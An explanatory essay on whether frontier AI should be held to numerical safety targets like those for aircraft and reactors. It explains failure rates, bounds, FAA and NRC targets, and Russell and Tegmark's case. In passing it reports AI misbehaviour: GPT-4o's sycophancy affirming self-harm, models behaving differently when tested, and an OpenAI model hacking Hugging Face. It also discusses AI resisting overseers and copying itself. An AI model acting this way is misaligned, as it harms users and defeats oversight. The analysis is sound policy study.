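# Should AI Meet Numerical Safety Targets Like Those for Reactors and Aircraft?

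## Failure rates, bounds and targets: the basic ideas

A numerical safety target is a stated maximum probability or rate for a given kind of failure. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation have used such targets for decades. Aircraft certification aims to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Some AI researchers want governments to hold the developers of very capable AI to similar targets. The best known are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Russell puts the acceptable chance of human extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, in remarks published in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). The developer would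 have to prove that the risk is below the target. Some policy researchers call this "affirmative safety", and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of nuclear regulation.

Critics reply that nobody can show any such thing for a general-purpose AI. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a paper on the computational limits of checking AI systems, calls the demand for "9+ nines" of safety (a failure probability of one in a billion or less) "a fantasy". Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the aviation figure as an analogy that should raise standards of evidence. But it rejects the figure as a number to compute, because AI has no accident statistics to start from, no agreed list of ways to fail and no stable conditions of use.

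The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is natural, but Hubinger's chance per decade, the Boeing example's chance per generation of aircraft and a rate per flight hour are different quantities.

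### Failure rates and their units

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or use, such as an hour of operation, a year or a single use. When the rate is small, it nearly equals the probability of failure in one unit. For example, equipment that fails on average once in a million hours has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any particular hour.

Engineers choose the unit for a failure rate to suit the equipment. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes a general industrial standard, IEC 61508, that has two scales for this reason. It uses failures per hour for equipment that works continuously and failures per use for equipment that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shut-off.

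Lohn applies both scales to the best image classifiers of the time, which failed on at least one image in 100 even when allowed five guesses. That rate is good enough for the lowest grade of the standard when failures are counted per use. But if the same classifier processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, one failure in 100 images becomes 360 failures an hour, far too many for any grade on the hourly scale. To reach one failure in 1,000 hours, which aviation tolerates only where the effects are slight, the classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997, or about one error in 36 million images.

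The size of a risk also depends on the period it covers. A steady risk of one in a million per year adds up to about one in 10,000 over a century. Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade is roughly 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly, which it may well not be. Some risks come from a single event, such as the first use of a new kind of system, and extinction can happen only once. Such risks have a single probability and no observable rate. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, therefore separated risks over ten years, risks over 50 years and risks per event when collecting estimates of AI disaster.

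Public statements often omit the period that a probability covers. Russell compares the extinction figure with a tolerable chance of reactor meltdown "per year" but gives no period for extinction, though the natural reading is also per year. Axios attributes to Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, also with no period.

### Estimate, bound and target

Suppose a component has passed 1,000 trials without failing. What is its failure rate per use?

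An estimate of a failure rate is a best guess, and the true rate may be higher. If a system completes 1,000 trials without failing, dividing failures by trials gives an estimate of zero, which few engineers would believe. An old correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which makes the estimate one in 1,002.

A bound is a figure that the tester has shown the true failure rate does not exceed, under stated assumptions and at a stated level of confidence. If the component's true rate were three failures in 1,000 uses, it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 trials in a row, and a smaller chance if the rate were higher. A tester who sees 1,000 passes in a row can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no more than about three in 1,000, which is three times the estimate from the same trials.

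Confidence here describes the testing method. A tester who applied the same rule to a great many components would set the bound too low for at most one in 20 of them. For this component, the bound is either right or wrong, and the tester does not know which. For 99 percent confidence, the tester has to accept a looser bound, about 4.6 in 1,000, or run more trials.

The bound is justified only if the trials are independent, the component in service is the same as the one tested, and the trials resemble real use. If the trials took place in a warm laboratory and the component will work in the Arctic, the bound does not apply, and the 95 percent confidence level does not account for that mistake.

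A target, unlike an estimate or a bound, comes from a decision about how much risk people will accept. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that aviation authorities set targets by the severity of the failure, so one that causes no more than discomfort or a little extra work for the crew may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. If the target for the component is one failure in 100 uses, the 1,000 trials are more than enough to show that the component meets it. If the target is one in 1,000, the estimate is almost equal to it but the bound is well above it, so the component may be good enough, but the tester has not shown that it is. If the target is one in a billion, the 1,000 trials provide almost no evidence that the component meets it.

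Navaie's paper illustrates the gap between an estimate and a bound. Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment to see whether any cited an independent check of its central claim, and none did. The estimated rate is 0 percent, but the upper end of the 95 percent range is 27.8 percent. Navaie uses the upper figure to conclude that such checks cannot be common in the field. That is the right way to argue from a small sample, although only one reader coded the papers.

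The percentages that AI researchers give for the risk of extinction are loose estimates. Axios remarks that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Russell and Tegmark want developers to give an upper bound on the risk instead, and they want that bound to be below a target.

### Frontier models and empirical alignment

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used on it. Most frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Many now also work as agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

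Developers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is usually done. In pre-training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until they capture patterns in a vast body of data. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The model may learn something different from what its developers meant to teach. In one experiment described in the report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, a problem that nothing in its training record would have revealed.

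Alignment is the effort to make AI do what its developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that many definitions also cover an AI's goals and values. Scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice researchers work on behaviour. Here, empirical alignment means this practice of making AI safe by training models and judging them by their observed behaviour and measurements of their internals. Developers filter harmful material out of the training data and reward good conduct. They run standard tests and employ red teams, people who try to provoke the model into misbehaving. Some also examine the model's internal workings or monitor its written reasoning. When developers find a fault, they retrain the model and test it again.

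This has made models better behaved, but it does not produce the kind of figure a safety target requires. Casper and colleagues explain that the worst behaviour testers find is a *lower* bound on the worst the model can do, whereas the target requires an upper one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how readily a new version of its GPT-4o model flattered users, and after release the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

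Casper and colleagues add that methods for setting quantitative limits on AI behaviour might one day give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but cannot yet do so for frontier systems. Russell and Tegmark both sat on the document's steering committee, so the agreement on this point is unsurprising, but the contributors also included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

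### Why a frontier model is an open-ended system

The bound on the component held only if the trials resembled real use. Engineers can meet that condition for a pump because they can list the pressures, temperatures and flow rates it will operate under, and its task is to start on demand and keep running. An autopilot is more complicated, but it too takes input from a known set of instruments, performs a known set of tasks and is used within known limits of speed and altitude.

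Lohn uses automatic braking to contrast ordinary software with AI. In ordinary braking software, the designer decides in advance how the car should respond to each reading of radar and speed, and reviewers can compare the code with those decisions. An AI braking system determines the response on the road, after testing and certification are over.

An open-ended system is one whose tasks, inputs and surroundings nobody can list in advance. A frontier model is an example, because its users can type anything, attach any document and connect it to tools that did not exist when its developers tested it. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions for failure, and Navaie argues that no programme of tests can "close the denominator" of an open-ended system's failure probability. A tester can put a million questions to a model and report how often it failed on those.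 To work out a rate for the coming year, the tester would also have to know what people will ask, and how often.

Some of those people will try to make the system misbehave. Casper and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. An average over ordinary questions is a poor guide to what happens when someone is searching for a question that makes the system fail. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being tested.

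Openness is a matter of degree, and developers have some control over it. Lohn points out that carmakers can restrict self-driving cars to dry, sunny regions. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that an AI agent's capacity for harm depends on its access to the outside world and on what it has permission to do there. A customer-service chatbot, for example, cannot rent computers to copy itself onto. Each such restriction makes an AI system a little more like the pump, but also removes some of the generality that people wanted from it.

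### Which catastrophe

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or worse. People who warn of catastrophe do not always mean the same event.

A large accident is a malfunction, such as in a power grid or hospital network, that kills many people without anyone intending it. It is the closest counterpart to a reactor meltdown. Afterwards, people are still in charge and can repair the fault. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

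Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of AI, for instance by building a biological weapon. It can happen without any malfunction in the AI. Its probability depends on how many people would attempt it, how skilled they are and what other obstacles they face, so it is only partly a property of the model. Several developers have reported that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to Casper and colleagues.

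Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It could happen because an AI resists its overseers, or because people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. Casper and colleagues judged in July 2026 that AI systems were not yet capable enough for it, but noted growing evidence of the abilities it would require. Unlike an accident, it leaves nobody able to learn from the failure and fix it.

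Misuse or loss of control might lead to extinction, but the chance of extinction is smaller than the combined chance of the events that could cause it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. In that event, he wrote, "most people could die", which leaves open the possibility that they would not. If the chance of losing control were 10 percent, and half of such cases ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by that route would be 5 percent.

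Estimates that are quoted together therefore often refer to different events. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is for extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Axios a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover almost any of these events. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and existential risks into a single category. To set one figure for that category, a regulator would have to decide how a disaster that kills a million people compares with one that kills everyone. In the NDTV interview, Russell asked governments for an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence".

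## How reactors and aircraft are held to numerical targets

Aviation regulators already set limits of the kind that Russell wants for AI. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations covers the systems of large passenger aircraft, such as hydraulics and flight computers. A manufacturer must show that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. A failure condition is the state of the aircraft that results from one or more faults, such as having no means of steering. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

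### One in a billion per flight hour

The regulation defines an "extremely improbable" condition in words, as one not expected to occur in the whole service life of all aircraft of the type. The number comes from an advisory circular, which has no legal force and describes one acceptable way to comply. The current edition, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. For a hazardous failure, which might kill a small number of people, the figure is one in 10 million. For a major one, which might injure passengers or leave the crew struggling with extra work, it is one in 100,000.

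British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure when they certified Concorde. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

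The figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft or to a component. AI papers often miss this distinction. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) write in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that each key component must fail less than once in a billion flight hours, but a component may fail far more often than that if its failure alone cannot cause a catastrophe.

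Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives a second derivation, based on the fleet's total flying hours. If a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. If there are 100 catastrophic failure conditions and none is to occur in that time, each must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour. But Rushby points out that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. A fleet of 5,000 such aircraft would fly about 500 million hours, and if all 100 conditions had exactly the permitted probability, it would suffer about 50 catastrophes.

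The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. It also states that its probability values are not goals for accident rates. It has kept them since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed in this way have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better argument for the figure than either derivation.

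### Fault trees and redundancy

A manufacturer cannot fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers calculate the probability of a failure condition instead. They usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the failure condition to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities when any one of several failures would be enough, and multiply them when several must happen together, as long as those failures are independent.

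Aircraft can meet such small targets because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two independent hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-30,000 chance of failing in that hour. The chance that both fail is about one in 900 million, which is close enough because the FAA accepts results within a factor of three of the target. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first system also disabled the second, perhaps because a bursting tyre cut both sets of pipes, the chance would rise to about one in 30 million. Engineers therefore look for fires, leaks, bird strikes and shared design mistakes that could disable two systems at once. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and in general a single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely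 it is.

A worked example in the FAA's circular shows how a design can meet the numerical target and still break the regulation. It lists seven combinations of faults that would cause a catastrophe on a 2.5-hour flight. In one of them, a hidden fault has already disabled one part when a second part fails. The second part has a one-in-4-million chance of failing during the flight. Mechanics check for the hidden fault only every 1,000 hours, so it has a four-in-1,000 chance of being present. The chance of both is one in a billion per flight. All seven combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per hour, which is within the target. But the regulation also requires the chance of such a hidden fault to be no more than one in 1,000, and to meet that limit mechanics would have to check every 250 hours. The design also breaks another rule on hidden faults.

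A fault tree produces an estimate rather than a bound. The FAA acknowledges that records of component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate calculation, so it tells manufacturers to make cautious assumptions.

### Why software has no failure rate

Pumps wear out, and their makers can count how often each kind fails. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur. Testers also cannot measure very low failure rates directly. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000 uses. A billion hours of testing would take 114,000 years.

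Regulators therefore look at how a company developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the FAA recognises as one acceptable method. It has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for software with no effect on safety. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the stages of work as planning, development, verification, control of versions and changes, and quality assurance. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, developers had to meet 66 objectives at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. At level A, for example, developers must derive tests from the written requirements and show that the tests thoroughly exercise the branches of the code. This also exposes code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. For some objectives, someone independent of the development team must check the work.

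None of these objectives is a failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that engineers assign numerical safety objectives only to hardware, and that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. DO-178C states that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

Lohn quotes that warning, but then sets the levels beside hourly failure rates, with level A at one in a billion, as a rough guide for AI designers. Levy and Perl (2026) make a stronger version of the mistake in *Bounding the Black Box*, where they treat DO-178 and the one-in-a-billion figure as parts of a single method. They conclude that aviation proves "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds" are possible for highly complex systems, and propose the same figure for an AI braking system. Aviation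 does not support that conclusion, because nobody verifies that an aircraft's flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours. The misunderstanding also appears outside AI research. *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a paper on methods of developing aerospace software, includes a component's failure rate among the things that determine its level, but the level is set by how severe the effects of a malfunction could be.

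A fault tree that includes software needs an entry for it, and one option is a failure rate of zero. Jones (2024) objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that an investigator who believed this figure could never name software as the cause of an accident.

It is also unclear why more checking should justify a claim of fewer failures. Rushby calls this a conundrum and favours an answer from earlier work on software reliability, which is that extra checking raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. If an assessor is 99.9 percent sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it causes a safety failure on any one use is at most 0.1 percent. However, the 99.9 percent is the assessor's judgement, and nobody can measure it.

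The evidence that the process works is mostly the safety record. In 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Rushby wrote that investigators had never attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. But *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) found no public evidence of the defect rate that level A achieves, and it cites an analysis in which level A code did not have significantly fewer anomalies than level B code. Rushby attributes some of the safety record to factors outside the standard, including experienced companies, cautious design and thorough investigation of every accident.

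### The American safety goals for reactors

Nuclear regulators began with the risk of an accident rather than the failure of a single part. In 1975 the new US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a method that calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that would together cause it. The study estimated the probability of damage to the reactor core, then of a release of radiation, illness and death. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) recounts that critics found gaps in the study's coverage of risks such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year was of a type the study had ranked among the most probable, and it restored interest in the method.

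The NRC then had to decide what result was good enough. It issued trial safety goals in 1983, evaluated them, and, according to its records, adopted a final policy statement in 1986. The statement sets two objectives by comparing the risk from a reactor with risks that people already bear. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first objective is equivalent to a yearly risk of about one in 2 million, and the second to roughly one in 500,000.

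These objectives are difficult to apply directly, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, the local population and how quickly people leave. NRC staff therefore use two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged, and its benchmark is one in 10,000. Large early release frequency counts only accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away, and its benchmark is one in 100,000. If the roughly 90 reactors operating in the United States all met the core damage benchmark exactly, the country would have about one such accident a century.

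To estimate these frequencies, analysts combine fault trees with event trees. An event tree works forwards, from something going wrong to all the ways it might end. The table traces a loss of grid power, using invented but plausible figures.

| Stage | Chance of failure at this stage | Frequency of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | (starting event) | 1 in 20 per year |
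| The emergency generators fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 per year |
| The remaining means of cooling fail, and the core is damaged | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 per year |
| The containment building fails early, and radiation escapes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 per year |

This one sequence uses up half of each benchmark. A full assessment adds up many sequences and uses fault trees to calculate the chance that the generators or the cooling will fail. The last row is lower than the one before because reactors have successive barriers. An early NRC document describes metal cladding that seals the fuel, a steel coolant system that encloses the cladding, and a containment building that surrounds both.

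A plant's calculated risk depends on the analyst's assumptions as well as on the plant itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the nuclear industry, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The calculated risk of an accident was originally about 13 times higher at one than at the other, but the ratio fell to two after recalculation.

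### Laws, policy goals and designers' claims

For reactors, Tegmark cites a figure of one meltdown in 10,000 years, while Russell cites a one-in-ten-million chance per year. Tegmark's figure matches the NRC's benchmark for core damage at each reactor. That benchmark is not a legal limit. The NRC has said that the 1986 statement behind it "was not a regulation", although the statement influenced later decisions, such as when to require improvements at existing plants.

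Russell's figure is closer to what designers claim for new reactors. Westinghouse calculates a core damage frequency of about one in 2 million per year for its AP1000, and GE Hitachi calculates less than one in 10 million for its ESBWR, counting faults that arise inside the plant. These are the companies' own estimates for designs with little or no operating history. Britain also has an objective of one in 10 million per year, but for a much worse event than core damage.

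British regulators use two levels of risk. They regard a risk above the upper level as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, and one below the lower level as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For a worker at a large industrial plant, the upper level is a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year and the lower level is one in a million. Goldman and Tsotsos also give these figures. For a member of the public, the upper level is one in 10,000. Goldman and Tsotsos add that the chance of a reactor accident that could kill more than 100 people should be below one in 10 million per year. That is the nuclear regulator's objective, and the corresponding upper level is one in 100,000. The law itself requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable,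 and the numbers are guidance on how regulators judge whether they have done so.

| Requirement or figure | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely improbable", and never from a single failure | Catastrophic failure conditions in US airliners | Law |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each such condition | FAA guidance |
| 0.1 percent of other risks | Deaths near a US reactor | NRC policy goal |
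| 1 in 10,000 per year | Core damage at a US reactor | NRC benchmark |
| 1 in 100,000 per year | Large early release from a US reactor | NRC benchmark |
| Less than 1 in 10 million per year | Core damage in some new designs | Designers' estimate |
| 1 in 10 million per year | UK reactor accident killing 100 or more | Regulator's objective |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of a UK industrial worker | Upper level of tolerable risk (guidance) |

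### Looser nuclear rules since 2025

American nuclear regulation has been changing, partly to supply electricity for AI. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, AI companies want five to 50 more gigawatts of power by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to 20 years to develop.

In February 2025 President Donald Trump placed the rule-making of previously independent agencies, including the NRC, under White House oversight. In May he ordered the NRC to review its regulations and to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. In another order that month, he cited a global race to dominate AI and set a goal of having ten new large reactors under construction by 2030. The Department of Energy also began a pilot programme for reactors that do not need an NRC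 licence. If their builders later apply for one, NRC reviewers will concentrate on risks that the department has not examined.

The May order on the NRC also called for reconsidering two principles of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The other is the rule that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The order does not set a new benchmark for core damage, but the choice of dose model still affects whether a plant meets the 1986 cancer objective. If regulators decided that small doses were harmless, the calculated number of cancer deaths from a release would fall, and the plant would appear safer even though its equipment had not changed.

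Guerra and Khlaaf object that the order calls both principles unscientific without offering a tested replacement. They accept that cancer risk at low doses is hard to estimate, and that critics of the model can cite inconclusive data and the body's ability to repair damaged DNA. But the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation and other international bodies have considered this evidence and kept the model. Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that the departments of energy and defence, which the NRC must now consult about dose limits, have an interest in faster construction. They are wary of proposals to have language models draft licensing documents too, because licensing is meant to make people work out why a plant is safe. Their concern about the NRC's independence from the two departments is the more serious one for numerical targets, because a calculated risk depends on many assumptions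 that someone has to be free to challenge. They wrote six months after the May orders, too early for evidence of any effect on accidents.

### What makes the figures possible

Engineers can calculate these probabilities because they understand the physics of the equipment. They know how metal fatigues and how water carries heat away from fuel, and neither will change after certification. They can also list the ways a system might fail. The FAA gives the example of equipment that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complex, but the equipment can fail in only three ways that matter: it can raise a false alarm, give misleading information or stop predicting windshear.

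Aircraft designs also change slowly. Rushby notes that passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar and a new generation arrives only every 10 or 20 years, so lessons from one accident still apply to the next design. Long service also produces data. For years, engineers assumed that an aircraft would meet conditions requiring a stall warning on one flight in 100. In a study for the FAA, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre put the rate at about four flights in a million.

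The FAA does not ask for such figures where it cannot obtain them. It considers quantifying flight crew errors unfeasible. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the rule on probabilities, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate how likely a given failure is to matter. For that equipment, it instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

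## The case for holding AI to similar numbers

Russell and Tegmark argue that a developer of very capable AI should not go ahead without showing that the probability of catastrophe is low enough. They would allow no exception like the one the FAA makes for evacuation equipment. They have made this case in talks, testimony and interviews rather than in a single document. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

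1. Society requires quantitative evidence of safety from technologies whose failure could kill many people.
2. Advanced AI could do at least as much harm as those technologies.
3. Its developers should therefore have to show that the probability of catastrophe is at least as low, before they release a system or even before they build it.
4. Empirical alignment cannot produce such a figure.
5. Conclusion: advanced AI must wait for a method that can.

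A developer fails the test if it cannot show that catastrophe is unlikely, so the argument does not assume that catastrophe is likely. Russell took this position in December 2025, when he testified before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reproduces part of the exchange. Russell was asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He called it very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, and described one widely quoted figure of 25 percent as a best guess. But he said he had heard nothing from company heads to suggest that the risk was anywhere near one in 100 million per year, the level he thought people would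 accept, and that making the systems more capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move".

### Who holds which premise

Russell holds all four premises. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, he said that AI must become "much more like aviation, and nuclear power", and that developers should have to prove safety in advance, as the makers of medicines, aircraft and reactors do. He bases the second premise on the view that people's power over the world comes from their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would have more power. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that his research was about how to keep power "forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

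On the fourth premise, Russell blames the kind of AI that companies have chosen to build. He said in the 2024 talk that it is "impossible to make high confidence statements" about it. He also thinks researchers are wrong to talk of "making AI safe", as if AI were an alien spaceship that had landed on Earth and they had to make it harmless. He would rather they designed AI to be "safe by construction", so that it needed no testing. That goes further than aviation or nuclear power, where manufacturers both analyse and test their designs.

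Russell's alternative is what he calls an assistance game, in which an AI has to serve people's interests without knowing exactly what they are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, to leave most things as they are and to let people switch it off. He also wants engineers to build AI from parts they understand, so that they can analyse the whole as they would a power station. He reported progress, including a system that helps people play the video game Minecraft, but admitted that nothing of this kind was close to replacing ChatGPT, so accepting his argument means accepting a wait of unknown length.

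At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives, according to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). He believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing, but that if one company stopped alone, competitors would overtake it and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, a voluntary target would not work, because the company that took it most seriously would lose the most.

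Tegmark came to ask for a number in stages. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In 2023, the institute's *Oversight of AI Principles for Regulation Statement* called for licences that depend on developers "proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical". This requirement matches the third premise but doesn't include a number. Tegmark later asked companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of their systems.

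Russell and Tegmark also helped to plan *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international document that supports the fourth premise. It drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Like its successor, the 2026 document by Casper and colleagues, *The Singapore Consensus* made the comparison with jet engines and nuclear reactors and concluded that current methods cannot give such assurance for frontier systems. It suggested several routes to quantitative bounds, such as proving that AI-written code or AI containment measures meet precise requirements.

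This is weaker than Russell's claim. Song and colleagues were describing the methods of 2025 and hoped that research would improve them, whereas Russell thinks the technology itself rules out high confidence. Song and colleagues also left policy out of the document. A contributor from OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore agree that nobody can yet produce the figure without agreeing that a company should have to produce it. The document does not address the third premise, which is the one that divides such contributors from Russell and Tegmark.

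### Before release or before building

The proposals also differ on when a developer must supply the evidence. The Future of Life Institute proposed licences for deployment, but in the same statement it called for an immediate pause on developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell also spoke of deployment at a conference in Munich.

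A check at release suits a product that is harmless until customers have it. It may come too late for loss of control, since a model capable of resisting its developers could do so while they were still testing it. Regulators could instead check before the model is built, as they do with reactors, whose owners need permission to begin construction. At that stage there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue from the design that it will be safe. Only something like Russell's "safe by construction" could pass, because nobody can predict in detail what a frontier model will learn in training.

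### Total risk, loss of control and red lines

The word "catastrophe" in the third premise leaves open what a developer must show. The broadest version covers the total risk of a given outcome, such as extinction, by every route, as Russell's figure of one in 100 million does. The public cares about this total, but no developer controls it, because it includes misuse and the risk from competitors' systems. If the limit applied to AI as a whole, someone would also have to divide it among the companies, as British regulators divided the permitted risk among Concorde's failure conditions.

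Tegmark's narrower version covers only loss of control. According to Koch, Russell asked in Munich for developers to show that this risk is below a strictly defined threshold. It is fairer to ask a company about loss of control than about misuse, because loss of control depends more on the AI and its developer. However, people can also lose control by handing it to AI, and no one can tell from examining a model how much authority people will give it in ten years.

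Loss of control also has no sharp boundary. Russell describes it as a gradual transition in Gardels' *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, and the possible results range from disruptive cyberattacks to extinction. A single threshold would treat all these results alike. Koch's account of the Munich talk moves from a threshold for losing control to a figure for extinction as if the two were interchangeable, although not every loss of control would end in extinction.

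The most concrete version concerns red lines, which are things an AI must never do. Safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should stay in the air until the pilot lands it. Russell argued in 2024 that "safe" is too general a word for AI, because what counts as safe varies with context and culture. But some acts are plainly unsafe, and his examples were an AI that copies itself without permission, breaks into other computer systems or advises terrorists on building biological weapons. The developer would have to show in advance that its system will not do these things. As a backup, Russell suggested a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch for when it finds a violation. He wanted the lines to be clear enough for software to recognise a violation.

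Russell has compared these lines to core damage in nuclear regulation, in an article that *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces with a critic's comments. The comparison is good in one respect. Core damage need not kill anybody, but regulators can define it and set a benchmark for it without predicting how the accident will end. An AI copying itself to a stranger's computer is likewise a definite event that investigators could record. Gardels describes a case in which an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models. That act is on Russell's list, and people could recognise it without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

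The comparison is also weaker because nobody can model what follows when an AI copies itself. Core damage is a useful measure because engineers can estimate how often it would release radiation and how many people would then die. Without a comparable model for AI, nobody could turn even a very low rate of copying into a probability of catastrophe. Some lines are also hard to draw. Song and colleagues point out that the same laboratory protocol can serve medicine or weapons research, and that a user can sometimes split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. If people gave up control willingly, the AI might not cross any line.

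### Is AI more like software than a reactor?

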